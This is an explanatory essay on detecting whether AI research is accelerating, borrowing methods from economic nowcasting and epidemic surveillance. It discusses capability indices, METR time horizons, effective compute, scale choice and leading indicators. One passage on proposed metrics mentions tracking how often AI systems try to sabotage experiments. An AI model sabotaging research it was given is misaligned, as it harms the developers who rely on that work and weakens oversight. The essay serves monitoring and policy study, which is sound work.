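# Detecting accelerating AI research with the methods of economic nowcasting and epidemic surveillance

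## What an early warning of AI acceleration has to detect

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI development work that human researchers and engineers used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing training data. Unlike most other automation, it produces a better version of the tool that does the work. If each generation of AI systems speeds up the research behind the next, progress could become self-reinforcing.

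Governments, AI companies and the public would want to know early if AI research had begun to accelerate. Economists have a similar problem when they try to tell whether a recession has started, as do epidemiologists with a growing outbreak. In both fields the figures arrive late, contain errors and cover only part of what matters, and people have spent decades working out how to judge the present from them.

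### How AI research could feed on itself

In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the current version of the idea in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. This workforce could become huge because a company can run many copies of one program. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Their paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research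 almost at once, but usually has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

The first step is well under way. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters. One participant from a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built.

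The second step is much less certain to follow. Chan and colleagues list four frictions. Easy ideas run out, so each further advance takes more research. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither grows just because researchers work faster. Some tasks may resist automation. And some processes take a long time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. AISI notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The strength of the feedback relative to these frictions also determines how much time a warning would leave to respond.

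Participants in the CSET workshop often talked past one another, according to Toner and colleagues, because they had different pictures of how automation would go. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and each gain speeds up the next until humans have almost no part in it. In another, AI's share also grows, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off early. Some participants expected AI to automate coding and experiments but not, say, the invention of new research programmes, so the remaining human work would limit overall progress. Others thought people would keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI could not yet do. Automation rises at first in all of these futures, so an observer cannot tell which one is coming true just by measuring how much work AI does. An early warning also needs a measure of progress.

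### Level, pace, acceleration and uplift

Public discussion of AI progress tends to confuse four quantities. To tell them apart, suppose a capability index (a single score for AI models, estimated from many standard tests, or benchmarks) puts the best model at 100 in January, 106 in July and 115 the following January.

If a measure of AI capability rises from 100 to 106 in one half-year and to 115 in the next, the level of capability at the end is 115. The pace of progress is the gain per unit of time, which is six points in the first half-year and nine in the second. Acceleration is the rise in that pace, and the acceleration factor is the current pace divided by the earlier one, here 1.5. Neither a new record score nor a fast pace is evidence of acceleration by itself, because steady progress also produces new records and the pace may have been just as fast before.

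Researcher uplift, the fourth quantity, describes people's work and not the models that result: it is how many times faster researchers work with AI help than without it. It is usually smaller than the most impressive examples suggest. Take a researcher who spends half of the working week on code, and suppose that AI makes the coding ten times faster. Forty hours of work now take 20 hours plus two, so the uplift is about 1.8. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the uplift is

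1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes up half of research time (*p* = 1/2), even instant coding could at most double the overall pace of research. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues named one of the workshop's scenarios after it.

The second gap is between uplift and the acceleration factor. In a commentator's primer, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) explains that progress depends on computing power and data as well as research work, and that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Because faster researchers still share the same limited supply of chips, uplift can be large while the pace of progress hardly changes. Conversely, a company that buys far more chips may progress faster without any uplift.

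Even full automation of AI research may not accelerate progress. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, raised the possibility that it would only keep the current trend going. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed ever more research labour just to keep progress steady. The labour that AI adds might likewise only keep AI progress at its current rate.

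Definitions can hide the difference between automating research and speeding it up. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, so the term already assumes acceleration. AISI's wording, the growing delegation of research work, is better for detection because it leaves open whether progress speeds up. An early warning then has to detect a lasting rise in the pace of progress, and the extent of automation is separate evidence about why the pace rose. Chan and colleagues ask companies to report both.

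### Forecasts, nowcasts and alarms

A forecast is an estimate of the future, and a nowcast is an estimate of something in the present that has not been officially measured yet. An alarm is a rule that turns such estimates into a yes or no, usually so that somebody will act on the answer.

The first official estimate of first-quarter US GDP normally comes out in late April. An economist who estimates it in mid-February from job reports, retail sales and factory output is nowcasting, while one who predicts next year's growth is forecasting. A finance ministry that pays out emergency support as soon as unemployment rises by a fixed amount is using an alarm.

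Forecasts, nowcasts and alarms all have counterparts in AI. IFP cites a forecast, from a simple model by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems), that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A nowcast would be an estimate of how fast capabilities are improving this month inside companies whose newest models the public has not seen. Several AI companies have written alarms into their safety policies, as thresholds for automated research that trigger stricter precautions.

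Nowcasts and alarms both rely on indicators, which economists sort by timing. Leading indicators turn before the thing economists want to track, coincident indicators turn with it, and lagging indicators turn afterwards. Builders usually apply for fewer permits before a recession, payrolls shrink during it, and the average spell of unemployment often keeps lengthening after the recovery has begun. An indicator leads or lags only relative to a reference series, the measure whose turning points define the event. In a flu outbreak, for example, hospital admissions are a lagging indicator of infections but a leading indicator of deaths.

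Toner and colleagues apply this sorting to AI. Benchmarks of research skill can lead, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company hands it over. Records of how companies use AI reflect actual practice but tend to lag. Hiring could lag badly, since a company might sideline its human researchers well before it changed whom it recruits. Even the leading indicators may give little warning of full automation, which requires AI that can set research directions, because evidence of progress on such high-level tasks may appear only shortly before full automation itself. Whether an indicator leads also depends on the reference series. A benchmark score may lead the adoption of AI in research, but if the event to be detected is faster growth in capabilities, the score measures it almost directly.

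### Too late or false

An alarm can fail by coming too late, or not at all, or by going off when nothing has changed. With the same data, making one of these errors less common makes the other more common.

Suppose a clinic sees an average of ten patients with flu symptoms a week. If cases turn up independently, chance alone will push the count to 13 or more in about one ordinary week in five, and to 20 or more about once in five or six years. If flu then begins to spread and the expected count grows by 20% a week, it will pass 13 after two weeks and 20 after four. Moving the alarm threshold can therefore reduce false alarms only by delaying detection, or speed up detection only by adding false alarms. An alarm set at 13 would go off so often in ordinary weeks that staff would soon learn to ignore it, and raising the threshold to 20 would make it trustworthy but delay it by two weeks.

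Better data can reduce both delay and false alarms. If ten such clinics pool their counts, they see 100 patients in an average week. A threshold of 130 then detects the same outbreak after two weeks, with fewer false alarms than the single clinic's strict rule.

Both errors would be harmful in AI. Chan and colleagues stress the danger of acting too late, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build and an acceleration could outrun ordinary policymaking. The think tank IFP gives more weight to the dangers of acting hastily. Slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, and IFP fears that a frightened public would push politicians into crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

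An alarm may already have come late once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so a missed crossing would have done little harm in that case.

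### Why the older problems are a fair guide

Data on AI progress arrive late, as economic and epidemic data do. Companies usually announce benchmark scores when they release a model, by which time their own researchers have often been using it for a while. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that companies should publish their highest internal scores at regular intervals, such as every three months. Official economic statistics are already published on a fixed schedule, whether or not the news is good.

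The data are also noisy proxies for what people want to know. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect automation in real work. Surveys of the researchers themselves can be unreliable too. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

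Finally, the process may compound. One infected person infects several others, and in a recession people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads to more job losses. This makes delay harmful. If cases double every week, the outbreak will be eight times as large when the alarm comes three weeks late. AI research might compound in a similar way, though the frictions could also prevent this.

Toner and colleagues judge the evidence now available insufficient for measuring, understanding or forecasting the course of automated AI research, and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. These releases are patchy because collecting the figures takes effort that brings a company little reward, the details may help competitors, and a company looking for investors has a motive to publish whatever suits its story.

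More data would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because the workshop's optimists and sceptics about rapid progress could each explain away findings that didn't fit their view. When a model used a mouse and keyboard badly, sceptics saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. That is a reason to agree on what would count as an alarm while nobody knows which side the next result will support.

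### Where the resemblance ends

The parallel with recessions and outbreaks is mostly an analogy, not a finding of these authors, and it weakens in three places.

Economists and epidemiologists can run a proposed alarm on old data and count how often it would have been late or false, because the United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War and flu comes back every winter. There is no past acceleration of AI research to test an alarm on. If one is under way in 2026, it is the first. Researchers can use the earlier years of fairly steady progress to estimate roughly how often a rule would raise a false alarm. They can hardly estimate how quickly it would detect a real acceleration, because nobody knows what one would look like in the data.

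Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, so a single postponed release can look like a slowdown. The US government's monthly payroll survey covers more than a hundred thousand employers, so one firm's odd month barely affects the total. Having so few companies also makes confidentiality harder. Cotra considered having companies send their figures to a third party that would publish only an industry-wide number, but doubted that this would keep them anonymous, because outsiders could guess which companies were behind it.

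The last difference, which may matter most, is that much of the data belongs to the companies that an alarm would concern. Retailers and hospitals also report on themselves, but a recession call or a flu warning seldom leads to restrictions on the particular shop or ward that supplied the numbers. An AI company could face such restrictions, which gives it a reason to understate an acceleration, while its need for investors gives it a reason to overstate one. Outside inspectors do not fully solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them against the redacted evidence.

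One remedy would be a government agency with the power to collect such data in confidence, as central banks do with financial institutions. Cotra sees the appeal but would prefer the data to be published. She argues that the useful indicators are still changing, and that a small agency short of technical staff might fail to interpret them quickly enough or to persuade anyone when it raised the alarm. She compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments would have found it much harder to introduce containment measures if nobody else had been able to see the infection data.

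## Measuring the pace of AI progress

The reference series that economists use for recessions involves a good deal of judgement. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides the months when each recession began and ended. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee draws on six monthly series: household income excluding government transfers, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, industrial production, and two measures of employment. It has no fixed formula for combining them. The committee looks for a decline that is deep, widespread and lasting, and an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak one on another. In early 2020, activity fell so far in so many industries that the committee called a recession even though the decline lasted only two months.

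The committee needs several series because they turn at different times. Hall's *The business cycle dating process* calls this the basic problem of dating a cycle. For example, the committee dated the end of one recession to June 2009, although payroll employment kept falling for another eight months. It also waits for the usual data revisions, so its announcements come late. Since 1980 it has taken 4 to 12 months to announce the start of a recession and 8 to 21 months to announce the end. It announced the December 2007 peak in December 2008. Because it waits, it has not had to change a date since 1978. Its dates are of little use as a warning, but economists can test faster indicators against them.

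Epidemiologists can track an epidemic by counting infections, hospital admissions or deaths. Infections reflect the spread of the disease most directly, but many are never recorded. Deaths are easier to count but happen last. All three have a natural unit, the person, as employment does, so if a hospital had 100 flu patients last week and has 200 now, the number has clearly doubled.

AI capability has no standard unit, and an acceleration in it is harder to detect than a recession. A recession begins when economic activity stops rising and starts to fall, so the NBER committee that dates recessions only has to establish the direction of change. The best available AI models almost never get worse, so detecting an acceleration means comparing the sizes of improvements. Researchers have three main candidates for measuring these improvements: capability indices, time horizons and effective compute.

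### Capability indices

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near the maximum on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale with the following model:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of marks that model *m* gets on benchmark *b*. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. It is high if the questions are all about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

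Only the scores are known in advance. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them (by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values). The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. That is enough because two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

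Ho and colleagues put GPT-4, from March 2023, at a capability of 1.60. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, it should therefore score σ(3 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−1.2), or 23%. GPT-4.5, at 2.09, should score 57%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 88%. If a later model gained as much capability over GPT-5 as GPT-5 did over GPT-4.5, the score would rise only to 97%. Someone watching only this benchmark would see progress slow sharply, even though the index rose by the same amount both times.

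The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. The predicted scores would stay the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, uses the same method with different units and regularly updated scores.

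On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This figure depends somewhat on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly removed a random subset of the benchmarks, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A more basic weakness is that one number cannot describe a model with uneven skills. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards coding, a developer that specialises in coding will appear to speed up.

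### Time horizons

A time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work instead of an arbitrary unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model's expected success rate is 50%. The horizon does not measure how long the AI can work on its own, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

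METR's suite in the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program could mark automatically. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. (It used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt.) An AI agent then tried each task, usually six times. METR fitted a curve to the results:

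log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human the time *t*, α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which works out as 2^(α/β). The formula closely resembles the one behind the capability index, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty.

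GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success was far from 50% on many tasks of about this length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was that horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentator's post from early 2026, a larger set of tasks gave a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which means horizons were growing about tenfold a year instead of threefold. The latest figures are similar. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person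 about a working week.

### Effective compute

The third approach measures progress by the computing power that would have been needed to achieve it without better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, defines the effective compute scale-up between an older and a newer model as how many times the older model's computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the algorithms of the older one's time. It assumes they would have had about three months to adapt those algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power of the older one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

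Unlike a test score, this measure does not require anyone to judge how much better one model is than another, because computing power supplies the unit. Someone still has to judge when two models are equally good, which is difficult. Earlier studies compared models by how well they predicted text, which misses later improvements such as training models to reason. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would weigh benchmarks and other evidence to compare the models' economic value. No one can check the estimate for a large gap between models, because no one will train a 2018 model with millions of times its original computing power.

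METR needed the definition to give "3X acceleration" a precise meaning. Survey respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, or a millionfold in all, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. A threefold acceleration therefore means three tenfold steps a year instead of one, so the definition measures growth on a logarithmic scale. The eight experts surveyed gave such an acceleration a median chance of 20%, and ten forecasters with strong track records in other fields gave it 8%.

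Measured acceleration also depends on the years chosen for comparison. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their index sped up in the spring of 2024, from about 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A future pace of 1.05 units a year would be three times the earlier rate but only one and a half times the later one. METR's summary of its survey uses two comparison periods. It informally describes a threefold acceleration as fitting the progress of the three years before GPT-5 into each year, while the formal question uses a period that starts in 2018. If progress did speed up in 2024, the informal version requires a faster pace.

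### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose the best model's time horizon is 1 hour in one year, 4 hours the next and 16 hours the year after. It is correct to say either that the pace has quadrupled, because the horizon gains 3 hours and then 12, or that the pace is constant on a logarithmic scale, because the horizon doubles twice each year.

The same data can show acceleration on a linear scale and a slowdown on a logarithmic one. If the horizon grows from 1 hour to 3 in one year and to 6 in the next, the yearly gain rises from two hours to three, but the growth factor falls from three to two.

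A little calculus shows where the disagreement comes from. Let *x* be capability on one scale and y = f(x) the same capability on another, where *f* is any smooth function that always increases. Then

y′ = f′(x) x′

y″ = f′(x) x″ + f″(x) (x′)²

where primes on *x* and *y* stand for rates of change over time: one prime for the pace, two for the acceleration. Since f′(x) is positive, the first line means that whenever capability rises on one scale it rises on the other. The second line has an extra term, f″(x) (x′)², which depends on how the new scale bends relative to the old one. If *f* is a straight line, this term is zero. If *f* is curved, steady progress on one scale will show up as acceleration or slowdown on the other.

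The best-known charts of AI progress have different shapes. Since 2024, progress on the capability index looks fairly straight, while the time horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the horizon quite well: the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where *C* is capability. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 every year, so much of the contrast between the charts comes from plotting the horizon on a linear axis. An acceleration that appears in both the index and the logarithm of the horizon is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two measures are so closely related, particularly as both rely heavily on similar kinds of tasks.

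Ratios of horizons are easy to over-interpret for the same reason. The newsletter Understanding AI calculates that GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. This is the correct ratio of working times, but it does not mean that GPT-5 is 5,400 times as capable. Similarly, a student who can solve a ten-hour problem is not 600 times as good at mathematics as one who can solve a one-minute problem.

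### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

Changing the scale doesn't affect whether one model is better than another, whether the best model has improved, or whether a decline has begun, as long as the new scale keeps models in the same order. The same is largely true of NBER's recession dates, because a series peaks in the same month whether one plots it in dollars or in logarithms.

Comparisons of when a level of capability was reached also hold on any scale. If one developer takes twelve months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-4.5 and another takes six, the second was faster. The same is true when progress reaches a forecast level early. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this much too low,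 and the horizon of a working week that Faisal reports for November is well beyond it. Progress was therefore faster than she had forecast, whatever the scale. Showing that her forecast represented steady progress would take a further argument, because she made it by extrapolating a doubling time.

An acceleration factor can change when progress is measured on a different scale. Replacing hours with their logarithms generally changes the factor, although changing only the zero or unit of an index does not, so multiplying every value by ten and subtracting 500 leaves it the same. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as roughly twice the earlier pace, is therefore specific to the capability index on which METR measured it.

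A sudden speed-up is an exception, because the ratio of the pace just after it to the pace just before is the same on every smooth scale. Capability is practically the same at both times, so f′(x) is too, and it cancels out. A sharp break in the trend is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gradual bend. But AI companies release too few leading models for anyone to measure the pace over a few weeks. Analysts have to fit trends over a year or more on each side of the supposed break. Capability changes a lot over that time, so the choice of scale matters again.

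### What could justify one scale over another

A good reason to choose a scale is that it matches the process behind the numbers. When an outbreak grows from 100 cases to 200, 400 and 800 in successive weeks, epidemiologists say it is growing at a constant rate. They use logarithms because each infected person infects about the same number of others. If the rate rises, something has changed, perhaps because a more contagious variant has arrived or people have started meeting indoors. A hospital manager cares about the absolute number of cases, because every patient needs a bed.

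For AI the process is much less well understood, but there is some support for measuring progress by the capability index or the logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If computing power grows by the same factor every year and algorithms improve at a steady rate, the index should rise steadily, and a bend would need an explanation. METR likewise found that an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A trend that has been straight is a convenient baseline for detecting change, although its straightness alone cannot prove that equal distances are equal amounts of progress.

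Another possible justification comes from the tests themselves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In their statistical model, a given gain in ability multiplies an AI's odds of success by the same factor on tasks of every difficulty, apart from some random variation, which gives the unit of ability a concrete meaning. Once shifted and rescaled, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons.

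Human time was a less even measure of progress than ability. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so it was much easier for a model to get from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Progress would therefore seem rapid up to 30 minutes and then slow down. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be similar ranges among tasks longer than a day, where there is little data so far. A curve fitted to METR's old tasks could not reveal them.

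The capability index makes a similar assumption, that benchmark scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. In the example above, the S-curve makes the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 slightly larger than the step before it (0.56 units against 0.49). A straight line would make it slightly smaller, because the score rises by 31 points, compared with 34 in the previous step. If the two steps had taken equal time, the S-curve would imply a small acceleration and the straight line a small slowdown. Fitting many benchmarks together should reduce such differences, but an acceleration factor of 1.1 on an index like this is still very weak evidence that progress has sped up, while a factor of 2 would be harder to attribute to the choice of curve.

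One could also choose a scale by its consequences, as the hospital manager does. Hours of human work have a clear economic meaning because employers pay for them, and a company that can delegate week-long projects to AI has gained more than one that can delegate two-hour errands. This would justify plotting horizons in plain hours if hours on the test matched hours at work, but Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do not. At a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant, the doubling time would be unaffected. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, which would mean that the two measures also give different rates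 of progress.

The capability index and the logarithm of the time horizon are the most reasonable defaults for detecting acceleration. Anyone using them should state the scale and the comparison period along with the acceleration factor, and check whether models are also reaching fixed levels earlier than expected.

### Why measurement is getting harder

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This is a particular problem for early warning because saturation is worst for the newest models, which are the ones that would show an acceleration. In METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

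METR had already tried to keep its tests ahead of the models. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next month, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but even with the larger suite the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans over three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

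The November update therefore adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Calibrating such tasks takes a lot of human work. If four people each attempted a hundred 40-hour tasks, they would work 16,000 hours, which is about eight years of full-time work for one skilled professional. The alternative is to estimate how long a task would take. Nguyen and Fithian note that even in the older suite, 29% of the tasks had no valid human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

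Errors in the human times can distort estimates of time horizons much more than estimates of how fast they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels out of a growth rate. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

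Replacing saturated tests creates another problem, which epidemiologists faced during the COVID-19 pandemic. When people switched from laboratory tests to home tests, many infections dropped out of the official counts, so the numbers before and after the switch were no longer comparable. A new set of AI tasks can likewise bend the measured trend, and analysts could mistake that for a real change in the pace of progress. They can address this by running some of the older models on the new tasks, so that the two sets of results overlap. Even then, measurements at the top of the scale remain uncertain for a while. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet.

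The tasks that matter most for research may be the hardest to score. AI companies train models by trial and error, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Such tasks are also convenient for benchmarks, so benchmarks tend to concentrate on the skills that are improving fastest. In its update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the bottleneck in AI research is choosing what to investigate, an index based mainly on automatically scored tasks could accelerate for some time before the research does.

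## Leading indicators inside AI developers

A capability index can show an acceleration only once better models exist. The research behind those models changes earlier, so measuring how AI companies work might give more warning. There are many possible measurements, and economists have long experience choosing among such indicators.

### How economists choose leading indicators

In 1937, as the United States slid back into recession, the Treasury asked NBER which statistics would best show that a recovery had begun. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns replied in 1938 with a study of 487 monthly and quarterly series. They compared the turning points of each series with the dates of past recoveries, picked out 71 that had been fairly reliable, and listed 21 of these as the most trustworthy.

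NBER economists later applied similar tests to recessions. A good leading indicator should turn before every recession, by roughly the same number of months each time, and give no false signals in between. There should also be a causal reason for the lead. Building permits meet this last test because builders need a permit before they start work, and construction then employs people for months.

Without the causal test, many useless series would qualify by chance. If a series unrelated to the economy has an even chance of falling in the months before any given recession, it has about a 1 in 32 chance of falling before five recessions in a row. Among 487 such series, about 15 would fall before all five.

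Even a good indicator sometimes fails, so economists average several. The best-known American composite is the Leading Economic Index of the Conference Board, a business research group. Its ten components include building permits, share prices, new claims for unemployment benefit and working hours in factories. Some of these jump around far more than others. To keep the jumpiest from dominating, the Conference Board weights each component's monthly change by the inverse of its volatility *v* (the standard deviation of its monthly changes), and scales the weights to add up to one:

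w_i = (1/v_i) / Σ_j (1/v_j)

Here is an invented month for an index with three components:

| Component | Volatility | Weight | Change this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory working hours | 0.5% | 0.8 | −0.5% | −0.4 |
| Building permits | 4% | 0.1 | −6% | −0.6 |
| Share prices | 4% | 0.1 | +2% | +0.2 |

The index falls by 0.8%. A plain average would count the drop in permits twelve times as much as the drop in hours, although a 0.5% drop in hours is about as unusual as a 4% drop in permits. The weights adjust only for how much each component usually varies, not for how well it predicts recessions.

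### The recession that did not come

The U.S. Leading Economic Index fell for 23 months in a row from early 2022. When it rose in February 2024, it was 13.3% below its peak, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Edges Up in February* (2024). Nationwide's *Caught in the LEI* calculates that since 1960, recessions had started an average of about three months after the index had dropped by 5%. The decline reached 5% in November 2022, and the next month the Conference Board published *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022).

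No recession followed. In *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, the Conference Board still expected GDP to shrink in the middle of 2024. A month later the index had fallen again, but the Board withdrew the forecast because six of the ten components had improved over the previous six months. In *Misleading Indicators Still Misleading*, a commentary for investors, Yardeni QuickTakes accused the Board of changing its rule of thumb instead of admitting that the index had been misleading.

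One explanation is that the index no longer matched the economy. Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm quoted by Business Insider, pointed out that five of the index's components cover goods and three cover finance, while only one, unemployment claims, covers services, which make up most of the economy. The pandemic and its aftermath had disrupted the usual relationship between goods and services.

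The index's earlier record may also have looked better than it was, because revising an index after each disappointment makes it fit past recessions partly through hindsight. According to Haver Analytics, 40% of the series in the index in the 1980s and 1990s are no longer in it. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, for instance, the Conference Board added a measure of credit conditions and dropped the money supply.

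The index has remained hard to interpret. In June 2025 it met the Board's criteria for a recession signal for the third month running, but PYMNTS's *Third Straight Conference Board Drop Flags Recession Risk for Credit Portfolios* noted that the Board did not forecast a recession. *The economic data is improving, even with investors still bracing for trouble* (Mark, 2026) reports that the index had recovered slightly by October 2026, up 0.1% over six months despite a 0.3% fall that month. That is weak for an economy whose GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

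### Sorting the AI candidates

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Four mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The other ten bear more directly on automation or progress. The paper describes capability evaluations as leading indicators and many of the rest as lagging, since those record automation that has already happened. The table separates out a coincident group, which is not in the paper, for measures that should change as companies hand work over to AI.

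| Metric | Timing relative to automation | Another reason it might change |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Leading | Test questions leaked into the training data |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Leading | The participants had different skills |
| How researchers spend their time | Coincident | The company changed its priorities |
| AI's part in major decisions | Coincident | Staff play down AI's role |
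| Actions AI may take without approval | Coincident | Written rules differ from practice |
| How the company divides its computing power | Coincident | Models became cheaper to run |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Coincident | Novelty, or rising expectations |
| Number of researchers | Lagging | Funding or strategy changed |
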